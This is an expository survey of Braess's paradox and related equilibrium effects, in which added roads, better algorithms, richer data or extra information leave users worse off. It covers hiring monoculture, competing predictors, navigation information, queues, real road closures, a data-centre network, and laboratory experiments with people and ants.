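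Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates, with some mistakes. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. A vendor offers both firms an algorithm that ranks more accurately than either firm does. The firms' own mistakes are independent, but if both use the algorithm, they get the same list with the same mistakes.

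Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. If this factor is 2 for the firms' own rankings and 2.15 for the algorithm, a firm's own list has the best candidate on top 57% of the time and the algorithm's list 59% of the time. These are the average values of the two hires, with firm 1's first:

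| | Firm 2 uses its own ranking | Firm 2 uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses its own ranking** | 1.241, 1.241 | 1.230, 1.272 |
| **Firm 1 uses the algorithm** | 1.272, 1.230 | 1.233, 1.233 |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both use it and the average total falls from 2.48 to 2.47. A planner who could choose each firm's ranking would give the algorithm to only one of them, which would raise the average total to 2.50.

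The algorithm raises the average value of the hire made by the firm that goes first, from 1.43 to 1.47. But the firm that goes second now has to take the second name on the same list, and the average value of its hire drops from 1.05 to 1.00. With its own list, it would have had a chance to spot the best candidate if the first firm had missed them.

The harm occurs only in a narrow range of accuracy. If the algorithm's factor is above about 2.22, its accuracy outweighs the shared mistakes and the total rises. If it is between 2 and about 2.14, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own ranking. In either pure equilibrium, only one firm uses the algorithm, and the total also rises. But that range also has a mixed equilibrium, which is slightly worse for both firms than having no algorithm.

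### When shared mistakes outweigh accuracy

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that a harmful algorithm of this kind exists, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, whenever two conditions hold:

- **Preference for the first position.** When two independent and equally accurate rankings have different candidates on top, the top candidate of either ranking is on average better than its second.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** The firm that hires second does better on average if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

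Preference for the first position makes independence valuable. If two lists agree on the top candidate, the firm that hires second gets a second choice whichever list it uses, but if they disagree, its own list gives it a top choice.

We can find the harmful algorithm by starting with one that is only as accurate as the firms' own rankings and gradually improving it. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own ranking, but by the time the algorithm is almost perfect, the firm prefers the algorithm. At some accuracy in between, about 2.14 in the example, the two choices give it the same payoff. Because firms do better against weaker competition, this payoff is lower than when both firms used their own rankings. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, using it is the dominant choice, but the firms' total payoff is still lower than when both used their own rankings.

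The Mallows model always meets both conditions. Rankings based on scores with normally distributed errors meet them when there are three candidates, but Kleinberg and Raghavan don't know whether this extends to larger pools. With 15 candidates and errors that are very large more often than normal errors are, a firm can do better by sharing its rival's list than by using its own equally accurate one. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, the second name on a shared list is on average exactly as good as the best remaining name on a separate list, so a firm does no worse by sharing a list.

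### How much could employers lose?

The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one with three candidates, the hires are about 4% worse in total. In another with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average drops from 0.552 to 0.551. Kleinberg and Raghavan left open how large the loss can be.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the price of anarchy is at most 2 for any number of firms and rankings, as long as no candidate has a negative value. No new algorithm can therefore cut the total value of the hires by more than half. Their proof requires every ranking to be "stochastically consistent", which means that for any two candidates and any two places on the list, with everyone else's place fixed, the better candidate is at least as likely as the other to get the higher place. The Mallows model and scores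 with normally distributed errors both meet this condition.

The proof is a smoothness argument based on what each firm would get if it alone switched from its equilibrium ranking to the one it would use in the optimum. If the candidate it would hire in the optimum is still available, the firm does at least as well on average as it would in the optimum. Otherwise, an earlier firm has already taken that candidate. The candidates already taken are all hired in the equilibrium, so together they are worth at most the equilibrium total, *W*. If the optimum is worth *O*, the firms' payoffs from switching therefore add up to at least *O* − *W*. No firm gains by switching at equilibrium, so *W* is at least *O* − *W*, and therefore at least half of *O*.

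A new algorithm can come close to causing this loss. Suppose a very large pool has one candidate worth 1, another worth slightly less, and the rest worth nothing. All *n* firms use a shared ranking that puts the two good candidates somewhere in the top *n* places, so the firms hire both. A vendor offers a ranking that always puts the best candidate first but orders everyone else at random. If all the firms use it, one hires the best candidate and the others almost certainly miss the second-best. A firm that went back to the old ranking would lose more from a smaller chance at the best candidate than it would gain from a better chance at the second-best. With many firms, the total falls from nearly 2 to about 1, while the optimum doesn't change.

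If rankings can be inconsistent in any way, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. But if bias is limited, so that the right order of two candidates is always at least 80% as likely as the wrong one, Kleinberg and colleagues' bound rises only from 2 to about 2.56.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that even these modest losses may be overstated, because firms' own judgements aren't independent. Hiring managers share biases, such as a tendency to overrate attractive candidates, and different algorithms often learn from overlapping data. In the extreme case where the two firms' own lists were identical, the algorithm would have raised the total in the three-candidate example from 2.43 to 2.47.

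A shared algorithm could also combine many independent assessments. Hedden and Raghavan simulated firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates. Firms that all used the average of their separate estimates made the best hires, closely followed by firms that each used their own estimate. Firms that shared a single estimate, no more accurate than any one firm's own, made the worst hires. But a combined algorithm could be expensive to build because someone would still have to gather all the separate information.

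There is little evidence from real labour markets. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) explains that employers who depend on the same vendors produce linked outcomes for applicants, but finds that researchers have mostly studied hiring algorithms from a single employer's point of view. Losses of a few percent, like those in the examples, would be hard for any one employer to notice.

### Better data for competing predictors

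Rival services can also make the same mistakes without sharing an algorithm. *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) studies providers that compete for users by making predictions about them. Better data would make any single provider more accurate, but when several providers compete, it can leave users with less accurate predictions.

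Suppose three film services each recommend either a comedy or a drama, and 60% of users want a comedy. Each user picks at random among the services that recommend what they want, or among all three if none does. At first the services have no information about individual users, so each has to recommend the same thing to everyone. At equilibrium, two recommend comedies and get 30% of users each, while the third recommends dramas and gets 40%. Every user finds a service that suits them.

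Better data then lets all three services distinguish two equally large groups. In the first, 60% want a drama, and the services again split two to one. In the second, 80% want a comedy. All three services recommend comedies to this second group and each gets a third of it, because a service that switched to dramas would get only the 20% who want one. That 20%, which is 10% of all users, no longer gets the right recommendation from any service.

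| Users with the right recommendation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Best that one service could do alone** | 60% | 70% |
| **Optimum with three services** | 100% | 100% |
| **Equilibrium with three services** | 100% | 90% |

The optimum stays at 100% because a planner could always have one service recommend comedies and another dramas. The services' combined market share is always 100%, so users bear the entire loss. They still do better than the 70% they would get from a single service with the same data.

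The general rule for two possible answers depends on the minority in each group, meaning the share α of its users for whom the more common answer is wrong. If all *m* services give the more common answer, each gets 1/*m* of the group. One of them gains by switching to the other answer if α is above 1/*m*, and then every user in the group finds a service that is right. If α is below 1/*m*, nobody switches and the minority gets the wrong answer. The share of users with no accurate service is therefore

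$$\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}\{\alpha(x)<1/m\}\big],$$

where the average is over all users, *x* is the group a user belongs to, and **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Data that shrinks a minority from just above 1/*m* to just below it does the most harm. This can cost up to a third of users an accurate prediction when there are three services, but at most a tenth when there are ten. Once the data is good enough to make the minorities very small, the loss disappears again.

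This result depends on users being able to tell which service is right for them, for instance by trying several. If they chose blindly among the same three services, the better data would raise the share of users who get the right recommendation from 53% to 67%.

Jagadeesan and colleagues also simulated competition on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs. They treated 50,000 photographs as users who each want the correct label. Between three and eight providers trained simple classifiers to win as many of these users as possible. In each simulation, all providers used features extracted by the same existing image-recognition network. In a two-category task with five or eight providers, users did better with features from AlexNet, an older network, than with features from ResNet50, although ResNet50's features would make a single provider more accurate. With three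 or four providers, users did better with ResNet50's features. In a ten-category task, users did better with ResNet18's features than with VGG16's at every number of providers tested, although VGG16's features would make a single provider more accurate.

Changing networks replaces the old features instead of adding to them, so a planner might not be able to reproduce the old result with the new ones. The simulations show that accuracy for a single provider is a poor guide to accuracy for users, but they don't show whether the optimum stayed as high.

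In *A Market for Accuracy*, Einav and Rosenfeld (2025) ran a cleaner test, in which providers kept their old features and gained new ones. With two providers and only two features, every user got an accurate prediction from at least one provider, but with all the features, only 84% did. A planner could still have reached 100%, because a classifier can ignore features it doesn't need. More features had helped users before the providers began to compete, when each used the most accurate classifier it could find.

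In Jagadeesan and colleagues' basic model, this problem never arises with two equally popular providers. Users whom no provider predicts correctly still pick a provider at random in that model, whereas in Einav and Rosenfeld's market they go without. There, two providers that both predict a group's majority label share only the majority, so one of them gains by switching to the minority label once the minority exceeds a third of the group. Better data can remove that incentive by shrinking the minority.

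Einav and Rosenfeld's result comes from one learning process, which may not reach the best equilibrium. In their tests, competition itself increased the share of users with an accurate prediction by 17% to 64%, depending on the dataset and the number of providers, compared with a market where every provider used the same, most accurate classifier. On one dataset, five providers were enough to give every user an accurate prediction.

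### Telling drivers about more roads

Navigation apps can change traffic by telling drivers about roads they didn't know. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016), in *Informational Braess' Paradox*, asked whether this information can slow down the drivers who receive it. In their model, each group of drivers knows only some of the roads and chooses the fastest route using those roads. If all drivers belong to one group, learning about a road has the same effect as building it, so Braess's paradox is a special case of the informational paradox.

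In one of their examples, two roads lead from the start to a junction, two more lead from the junction to the destination, and a fifth bypasses the junction. There are 3.25 units of traffic in group 1 and 1 unit in group 2:

| Road | Travel time | Known at first to |
|---|---|---|
| A, start to junction | *x*/2 | group 2 |
| B, start to junction | *x* + 0.75 | group 1 |
| C, junction to destination | 4*x*/3 | group 1 |
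| D, junction to destination | 2 | group 2 |
| E, direct | *x* | both groups |

At first, 0.75 units of group 1 take B and C, the other 2.5 units take the direct road, and group 2 takes A and D. Every driver has a travel time of 2.5. An app then tells group 1 about road A. Now 1.5 units of group 1 take A and C, and the rest take the direct road. This slows A, so group 2 switches to the direct road too. The travel time rises to 2.75 for all drivers, including those who got the information.

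Total travel time rises from 10.63 to 11.69. A planner could have used the same information to cut the optimal total from 10.58 to 10.13 by keeping group 2 on its old route and sending only 0.61 units of group 1 over A and C.

This network is series-parallel, so building or improving a road there could never hurt drivers who all knew every road. Guaranteeing that information does no harm requires a stricter condition. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that if a network is a chain of pieces joined end to end, each with linearly independent routes, telling one group about more roads can never slow that group down, whatever the cost functions. In any other network, it can slow them down for some cost functions and some division of knowledge among the drivers. The result covers journeys between a single origin and destination, and an algorithm can check the condition quickly even for large networks.

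Milchtaich's two beaches meet this condition because each day is a choice between two options side by side. Adding a direct road that bypasses both choices would produce the layout in the example above. But the guarantee covers only the group that gets the information. In the version with two kinds of beach pass, where everyone's cost was 3½, making only one group's passes valid on both days cuts that group's cost to 3 but raises the other group's to 4½. Extending all the passes left everyone worse off because each group gained ½ from its own extra option and lost 1 from the other's.

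If only one group lacks full information and the app tells it about every road, a series-parallel network is enough to guarantee that the app won't slow the group down. Acemoglu and colleagues expect few real road networks to meet the stricter condition, a chain of pieces with linearly independent routes, so they conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice and that route guidance may make traffic worse. However, their theorem shows only that harm is possible for some travel times, not how often it occurs. They also proved that differences in what drivers know don't raise the worst-case price of anarchy. When travel times are linear, informing drivers can therefore add at most a third to total travel time.

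### A better service and a longer queue

Information can also make it harmful to upgrade something else. In *Queues with inspection cost* (2025), Clarkson, Avrachenkov and Altman consider customers who can pay to see how long a queue is before deciding whether to join it. They show that a more valuable service can make the average customer worse off, because people become willing to join a longer queue.

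Suppose customers can see the queue for free, one arrives every two minutes on average, and service takes an average of 1.25 minutes. Each minute in the system costs a customer 1, and the service is worth 2.45. People then join only when nobody is ahead of them, because joining behind even one person would cost 2.50 on average. The average gain per arriving customer, including those who leave without joining, is 0.74.

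If an improvement raises the value of the service to 2.55, people also join when one person is ahead of them. Someone who joins then expects to gain only 0.05, but also keeps the server busy when later customers might have found it free. The average gain falls to 0.66. If a planner kept admitting customers only when the server was free, the average gain would instead rise to 0.80. Without a planner, the service has to be worth about 2.68 before customers do as well as they did at 2.50.

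Clarkson and colleagues found such a drop in every numerical case they tried in which a better service made people willing to join a longer queue, though they proved only that it can happen. They expect congestion to build up more gradually in reality, because customers wouldn't all change their minds at exactly the same value. Lowering the cost of checking the queue never does harm in this model. Refael Hassin and Ricky Roet-Green had already shown that the average customer does best when this cost is as low as possible, and Clarkson and colleagues found that cutting it often helps more than improving the service by the same amount.

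## How common is the effect in real networks?

Whether a new road does harm depends partly on how many people drive. In the textbook version of Braess's network, one unit of traffic travels from S to T, and the shortcut lengthens the trip from 3/2 to 2. With half as much traffic, the same shortcut shortens everyone's trip, and with three times as much, nobody uses it.

### Too little traffic or too much

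Let *d* be the amount of traffic. Without the shortcut, drivers split evenly and the trip takes 1 + *d*/2. With it, everyone takes the shortcut as long as *d* is at most 1, and the trip takes 2*d*. The shortcut therefore makes the trip longer only if *d* is above 2/3.

When *d* is between 1 and 2, some drivers return to the old routes. Each congestible link then carries exactly one unit, and the trip takes 2, which is still longer than without the shortcut. From *d* = 2 onwards, the congestible links are so slow that the shortcut attracts nobody. It therefore does harm only when traffic is between 2/3 and 2 units:

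| Units of traffic | Trip without the shortcut | Trip with it | Price of anarchy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.00 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.00 |

The range in which the shortcut also improves the optimum is narrower, from 2/3 to 1 unit of traffic. The 1.4 network lies in this range because it is the textbook network with 0.71 units of traffic and every travel time multiplied by 1.4.

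Pas and Principio (1997), in *Braess' paradox*, showed that in Braess's original network, too, the new route does harm only at intermediate levels of demand, from 2.58 to 8.89 units. Braess's example had a demand of 6. Nagurney and Nagurney (2020), in *The Braess Paradox*, describe a later proof that drivers in any network with the paradox will stop using the new route if demand grows enough.

Traffic on a real road rises and falls every day, so a shortcut can help at noon and slow drivers down at rush hour. In the textbook network, the shortcut cuts each driver's travel time by 0.25 when there is half a unit of traffic. With one unit, it adds 0.5 to each driver's time and there are twice as many drivers, so eight quiet hours would only just make up for two busy ones.

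A simulation of moving vehicles in *The Braess Paradox in Dynamic Traffic* (2022) also found that a shortcut helped when demand was low. When demand was high, the shortcut lengthened the average trip by 9% to 21%, depending on road length and the speed limit.

### The price of anarchy at different volumes

An upgrade can multiply total travel time by at most the new price of anarchy. With polynomial costs, that ratio approaches 1 in very light and very heavy traffic, so an upgrade can do little harm at those volumes. Drivers hardly delay one another in light traffic. In very heavy traffic, the delay from congestion far exceeds the time a road takes when empty. If that delay grows with the same power of traffic on every road, the costs are close to those under which selfish drivers reach the optimum.

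The proof in *When is selfish routing bad?* covers many other cost functions, but only those that grow in a regular way. In the paper's counterexample, three parallel roads have smooth costs whose growth rate keeps oscillating, however light or heavy the traffic. The price of anarchy stays above a fixed number greater than 1 at every traffic volume. Standard formulas for road delay are polynomials, so they can't produce this effect.

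The same paper calculates the price of anarchy for a standard model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with trips between 528 pairs of places. The ratio is exactly 1 up to about 37,000 trips an hour. At the city's median volume of about 360,000, it is 1.005, so no road or set of roads in the model can add more than 0.5% to total travel time at that volume. The paper also reports a study of commuting students in Singapore that gave an upper estimate of the ratio between 1.11 and 1.22. An estimate that high allows for more harm from added roads, but it doesn't show that any occurs.

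Between the extremes of traffic volume, the ratio can rise and fall several times. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* shows that, with linear costs and a single origin and destination, the ratio can peak only at volumes where the set of fastest routes changes. In the textbook network, it peaks at one unit of traffic, when the old routes become as fast as the shortcut. A large network can have an enormous number of such volumes.

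*Regularity of the Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (Wang, Shao and Wu, October 2026) extends this analysis to networks where each pair of places has its own demand. For the usual kinds of cost function, the ratio varies smoothly with these demands, except on a set of combinations that a random choice has zero probability of landing in. With linear costs, the highest ratio within any region of demand where drivers keep using the same routes always occurs on the region's edge, where drivers are about to start or stop using some route. A planner who calculates the ratio for a few typical days could therefore miss the highest values.

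### How likely is the paradox in a random network?

Steinberg and Zangwill (1983), in *The Prevalence of Braess' Paradox*, derived conditions under which a new route slows drivers down in a general network. They concluded that the paradox is "about as likely to occur as not occur". By contrast, Zverovich (2018), in *The Likelihood of Braess' Paradox in Traffic Networks*, found that the probability of the paradox in Braess's four-junction layout is typically 10% or less.

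Zverovich's formulas help to explain the gap. Suppose all travel times are linear, and drivers use both old routes before the shortcut opens and all three routes afterwards. Let *a* and *b* be the amounts by which an extra unit of traffic slows the links leading to and from the shortcut, and let *p* and *q* be the same amounts for the two links it bypasses. If *g* units of traffic use the shortcut, everyone's trip changes by

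$$g\cdot\frac{ab-pq}{a+b+p+q}.$$

In Braess's network, the trip gets longer by 2 × (100 − 1)/22 = 9, from 83 to 92. Whether the trip gets longer or shorter depends only on which product is larger. If all four amounts are drawn at random from the same distribution, each product is equally likely to be larger. A new road that drivers would use alongside all the old ones therefore plausibly has about a one-half chance of making the trip longer.

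Many random shortcuts would not be used in this way. The paradox can occur at some volume of traffic only if the shortcut also saves enough time on empty roads, which lowers the probability. In Zverovich's simulations, the probability was 5% when empty-road travel times followed a uniform distribution, and about 6% for a distribution that he considers suitable for motorways and other main roads. It never exceeded 14%. When all the roads took a similar time to drive, it fell below 0.1%, because the shortcut and the link after it were almost never quicker than the single link they replaced. These figures give the probability that a shortcut does harm at some volume of traffic, so the probability at the volume a road actually carries is lower.

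Moreira and Zverovich estimated even lower probabilities for networks with a hierarchy of roads, from motorways down to local streets. In their model, lower-class roads are slower when empty and also clog more easily. Braess's network depends on the opposite pattern, in which the links that clog easily are the ones that are fast when empty. If both disadvantages grow by the same factor from each class to the next, the paradox can't occur. With four classes, it also can't occur if each class is at most 26% slower when empty than the class above, because two links can then never be quicker than one. But the model leaves out road length. A long stretch of motorway can take more time than two short streets, so real hierarchies may offer less protection.

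By contrast, Valiant and Roughgarden proved in 2006 that a large random network almost always has a set of links whose closure would cut travel times by a constant factor at some volume of traffic. Such a network has so many routes through its middle that crossing the middle takes almost no time, like the zero-delay shortcut in the textbook example. Congestion builds up only on the links next to the origin and the destination.

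This theorem uses a looser criterion than Zverovich's calculation, because it allows the closure of any set of links instead of one particular link. However, the network must be very dense. Chung, Young and Zhao explain in *Braess's Paradox in Expanders* that the average number of links at a junction must grow faster than the square root of the number of junctions. In a network with a million junctions, that means an average of more than a thousand links per junction, whereas a street corner usually has three or four.

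Chung and colleagues extended the result to sparser networks called expanders, in which every small group of junctions has many neighbours outside the group. They mention the internet and power grids as real networks with this property. The theorem requires a small group to have more than four outside neighbours per junction, and city streets don't meet this requirement. In a street grid, a square district of 10,000 junctions borders only 400 others. The theorem may therefore apply to communication networks, but it has little relevance to roads.

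### Simulated closures in Boston, London and New York

The best-known study of actual street maps is *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007), in which Youn, Gastner and Jeong simulated traffic on the main roads of three cities. They took the layout, distances and lanes from Google Maps and gave every road in Boston a speed limit of 35 miles an hour. In their delay formula, driving down a road takes 20% longer at full capacity than when it is empty, and almost four times as long at 30% over capacity.

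All the traffic in each simulation made the same trip, such as from Harvard Square to Boston Common. The researchers calculated the equilibrium, then closed one road at a time and calculated it again:

| City | Highest price of anarchy | Roads whose closure made the trip faster |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1.30 | 6 of 246 |
| London | 1.24 | 7 of 217 |
| New York | 1.28 | 12 of 319 |

Scientific American's *Removing Roads and Traffic Lights Speeds Urban Travel* reported that selfish drivers in Boston "typically" spend 30% more time than necessary, but that figure is for the worst traffic volume, 10,000 vehicles an hour. The researchers also tested the Boston closures at this volume. Even the best combination of closures could therefore have cut travel time there by no more than 23%.

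The study shows that real street layouts can produce the paradox under plausible delays, but not that the 25 roads slow anyone down in practice, since the researchers measured no journey times and left out all other trips. Youn and colleagues acknowledge that a road that harms drivers heading for Boston Common may help those going elsewhere. In the Sioux Falls model, which includes trips between hundreds of pairs of places and less abrupt congestion, the paradox could do almost no harm at the median volume.

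Observed traffic can make such models more realistic. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (Zhang, Pourazarm and colleagues, 2016), a later paper with the same main title, uses extensive traffic data from eastern Massachusetts to estimate where people travel and how they choose routes. Its optimum still comes from a model, because nobody can observe how traffic would flow if a planner directed every driver.

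### Stuttgart, 42nd Street and Seoul

Three stories about real closures appear again and again in writing on the paradox. None of them includes a controlled comparison.

The Stuttgart story goes back to a 1969 book by W. Knödel, whose seminar had prompted Braess's work. As Nagurney and Nagurney retell it, the city added a street to ease traffic in the centre, congestion got worse, and traffic improved after the authorities closed the street. In Murchland's milder version from 1970, which Moreira and Zverovich summarise, major road investments failed to bring the expected improvement until the city closed a cross-street. The order of events fits the paradox, but neither retelling gives traffic counts or journey times. Closing a cross-street also removes turning and crossing traffic from the junctions at its ends, which can speed up the main road even if no driver changes route.

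The story about 42nd Street in New York comes from a December 1990 New York Times article by Gina Kolata. The city had closed the street on Earth Day that year, and traffic flowed better than usual instead of coming to a standstill. Kolata suggested that this might be an example of Braess's paradox. But that day, 22 April, was a Sunday, when fewer people drive to work, and drivers who knew about the closure could have stayed away. A single day also gives drivers little time to settle into a new equilibrium.

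Seoul closed one of three main tunnels for maintenance in 1999, and traffic improved. Planners later demolished a major motorway into the centre, with a similar result, according to a 2006 newspaper report by John Vidal that Nagurney and Nagurney cite. According to a first-hand account of what appears to be the same tunnel closure, quoted in MetaFilter's *The Price of Anarchy* (2008), "car volumes dropped". In Braess's paradox, the same number of drivers make the same trips and all arrive sooner. If some people stopped driving, traffic could have sped up simply because there were fewer cars.

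Such drops in traffic are common after closures, and planners call them traffic evaporation. After a fire closed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, for example, the city's other bridges carried more cars, but the total number crossing the river fell. Some of the missing drivers may have been better off on public transport, while others may have given up trips they valued, so we can't tell from faster traffic alone whether a closure made people better off.

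In 2009, New York converted part of Broadway into a pedestrian plaza. This closure lasted longer than the Earth Day one, and Nagurney and Nagurney report that traffic improved in some places. But Broadway cuts diagonally across the street grid, so closing it also simplified several awkward junctions.

A convincing field test would measure how complete journey times changed after a closure for all the affected trips, and compare that with the change over the same period in a similar area without a closure. It would also have to count the people who stopped driving or travelled at a different time, because a city can't fix the number of drivers as a laboratory experiment can. The three stories are compatible with the paradox, but each has a simpler explanation. Youn and colleagues described the empirical evidence as "sketchy".

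### A data centre with fewer paths

The paradox can also occur in networks without drivers. Moreira and Zverovich cite a 2022 study in which Schäfer and colleagues demonstrated it in a laboratory-scale power grid. The study's simulations suggested that planned extensions to Germany's high-voltage grid could cause it too. Electric current settles into an equilibrium that obeys equations similar to those for traffic, even though no one chooses its route.

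*Fewer Paths, Better Performance* (Chen, July 2026) uses Braess's paradox to explain results from a data centre. The operators of a cluster of about a thousand processors, which runs an AI model for programming, replaced its network with a design called ZCube. The old network offered several paths between most processors. ZCube removes the top layer of switches and gives each pair of processors exactly one path. Network costs fell by 33%, and the processors handled 15% more work. For the slowest 1% of requests, the delay before the first output fell by about 41%.

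These are large improvements, and the operators did not change the processors or the software. But the figures come from a before-and-after comparison on one cluster over several weeks, so changes in users' requests to the model could account for part of the difference.

The old network doesn't meet the conditions of Braess's theory. Its switches assigned each stream of data to a path by a fixed formula that ignored congestion. They didn't move streams to faster paths, so the traffic never reached an equilibrium. Chen concedes that this is not the paradox "in the strict sense" but argues that both problems come from routing that ignores congestion. However, Braess's drivers do respond to congestion and ignore only the delay they impose on others.

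The layouts differ too. The old type of network connects its lower switches through several upper ones, forming separate two-link routes side by side, like Braess's network before the shortcut. Chen states that this makes the network full of copies of Braess's four-junction pattern, but without a cross link, adding another such route can't slow down selfish traffic between two switches.

Nor does the paper show that extra paths were the problem. When a formula assigns a few large streams to paths at random, the probability that any two share a path is approximately

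$$\frac{b(b-1)}{2m}$$

for *b* streams and *m* paths. For four streams, it is about 9% with 64 paths and 5% with 128. By this formula, which is Chen's own, more paths mean fewer collisions.

The new wiring better explains the improvement. The processors that read users' prompts were next to one another and sent a lot of data through the same few switches. ZCube spreads this traffic out by connecting neighbouring processors to different switches. In a simulation of such traffic with 128 processors, the busiest link carried 4.5 times the average load in the old design and 1.33 times in ZCube. ZCube still had only one path for each pair of processors when a few large streams ran between random processors instead, but the busiest link then carried about nine times the average in both designs.

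## Do people and AI agents behave as the theory predicts?

In laboratory experiments, paid players who try to keep their own costs low mostly end up worse off when researchers open a shortcut and keep everything else the same, although this takes dozens of rounds. AI agents have also shown Braess's paradox in some experiments, but in others they crowd together in ways that no equilibrium allows.

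### Paid drivers on Braess's network

Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues (2009), in *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks*, had groups of 18 people choose routes on Braess's layout, 40 times with the shortcut and 40 times without it. Each player on a congestible link paid 10 points times the number of players on it. Each constant link cost 210 points, and the shortcut was free. Without the shortcut, the theory predicts that nine players will take each route and pay 300 each. When the shortcut is added, the first player to use it would pay only 190. If all 18 use it, each pays 360, and a player who went back to an old route would pay 390. A planner would send two to four players over the shortcut, which would lower the average cost from 300 to 298.

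Without the shortcut, the players split almost exactly evenly on average. With it, an average of 14.8 of the 18 took the new route, so a trip cost at least 337 on average. The number taking it rose slowly towards 18 over the rounds, even though the players' earnings fell sharply. Rapoport and colleagues concluded that experience strengthens the paradox.

*Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2010) tested a larger network, where the equilibrium is harder to spot. The network had four routes, and adding two free links created two more. Ten groups of 18 students played 60 rounds with the extra links and then 60 without them. In equilibrium, the links raise each player's cost from 190 to 240, and even a planner could not use them to get the cost below 190. The students received 290 points a round minus their travel cost, so the predicted 26% rise in cost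 would halve their earnings. They earned an average of about $16 each, plus $5 for attending.

Five of the groups saw everyone's choices after each round, while the other five saw only how many players had shared their own route. These were the average costs:

| | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 31–40 | Rounds 51–60 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With the links, full information** | 228 | 235 | 236 | 240 |
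| **With the links, own route only** | 223 | 226 | 235 | 240 |
| **Without the links, full information** | 201 | 198 | 199 | 190 |
| **Without the links, own route only** | 199 | 196 | 195 | 190 |

In the last ten rounds, the links raised each player's cost by 36 to 40 points, compared with a predicted 50. Part of the gap comes from the network without the links, where players never divided themselves quite evenly. If everyone picked routes at random with the equilibrium probabilities, the cost there would be 203. The rest comes from players who kept using the old routes. With full information, about 8.6 of the 18 players did so in the first round and 2.4 in the last. Gisches and Rapoport suggest that some of them were trying to set an example.

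Practice seems unlikely to explain why costs were lower after the links were closed, even though every group played with the links open first. Costs rose with practice while the links were open, and the earlier experiment on Braess's own layout found no difference between groups that started with the shortcut and groups that started without it.

Full information made players worse off. While the links were open, players who saw only their own route took longer to move to the new routes and earned 11% more than fully informed players.

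Players behaved very differently from one another. In one typical group, one player never changed route within either network, while four others changed almost every round. The equilibrium predicted the number of players on each route much better than it predicted any one player's choices.

Gisches and Rapoport describe earlier experiments with groups of 10, 20 and 40 that clearly supported the paradox, and several others in which the effect was statistically significant but weaker. *Network architecture and traffic flows* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2009), which reports one of the weaker results, compared road improvements in two networks. In a network like Pigou's, players moved onto the improved road and wiped out their early gains, while in a Braess network their moves added to the loss. Traffic was close to equilibrium in both cases, and a simple model in which players repeat choices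 that have paid well explained most of the remaining differences.

### A wider road beside a metro

The Downs–Thomson paradox, in which a wider road draws passengers away from a railway until both get slower, also appears in the laboratory. Dechenaux, Mago and Razzolini (2013), in *Traffic congestion*, asked people to choose between a road and a metro. Total traffic on each was close to equilibrium, although individuals again differed persistently. When a change to the design created two equilibria, players had trouble settling on one, especially in large groups.

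*Public Transit Capacity and Users' Choice* adds a player as the transit operator, who sets the capacity before the others choose between road and public transport. More road capacity drew users away from public transport and raised total travel costs, as predicted. However, *Downs-Thomson paradox and public transit capacity choice in the laboratory* reports that cutting the road's capacity did not raise the group's payoffs, so a city that has already widened a road may not be able to undo the damage by reversing the change. One possible reason for the result is that operators had already kept more capacity than the theory predicts.

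### Information and evacuation

The upgrade can also be information. *An experimental study of the Online Information Paradox* tested whether news about road conditions during a trip can make a network perform worse. In 11 of the 12 groups, each with 12 people, the news worsened performance by a statistically significant amount.

Walking crowds seem to be less at risk. *Exploring Braess' paradox in pedestrian evacuation traffic* (2025) combined an experiment with a model of people leaving a large venue. The paradox did not arise in the busy evacuations studied when everyone knew all the routes, but it could occur when people knew only part of the network, which is more realistic.

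### Ants that take the short path

Ants of the species *Diacamma indicum* move to a new nest by tandem running, in which a few leaders learn the way and then go back and forth, guiding their nestmates there one at a time. In *Braess's paradox in tandem-running ants*, Das Bairagya, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026) built a version of Braess's network for these ants. Each of the two original routes had a short, narrow segment, where ants going in opposite directions get in each other's way, and a long, wide one, where they don't. A small bridge in the middle let ants combine the two narrow segments.

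A model with two ants travelling in opposite directions shows why the bridge could slow ants down. Suppose a narrow segment takes 2 minutes and a wide one 3.2, and sharing a narrow segment adds an average of 1 minute. Without the bridge, the trip takes 5.2 minutes if the ants choose different routes and 5.7 on average if they choose at random. With the bridge, the only stable outcome is that both take the two narrow segments, which takes 6 minutes. An ant that switched back to an old route would take 6.2 minutes.

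Eight colonies moved without the bridge and eight others with it. Total moving time divided by colony size was significantly longer with the bridge. Leaders used the two routes about equally when there was no bridge, but mostly chose the path made up of the two narrow segments when there was one.

Das Bairagya and colleagues don't think selfishness explains this, because the whole colony benefits from a quick move. In their model, a leader first wanders at random, so it is most likely to find the new nest by the shortest path. On each later trip, it has a probability of about 0.69 of repeating a path it knows, and otherwise it explores again. Simulated colonies that followed this rule chose paths in much the same proportions as the real ones.

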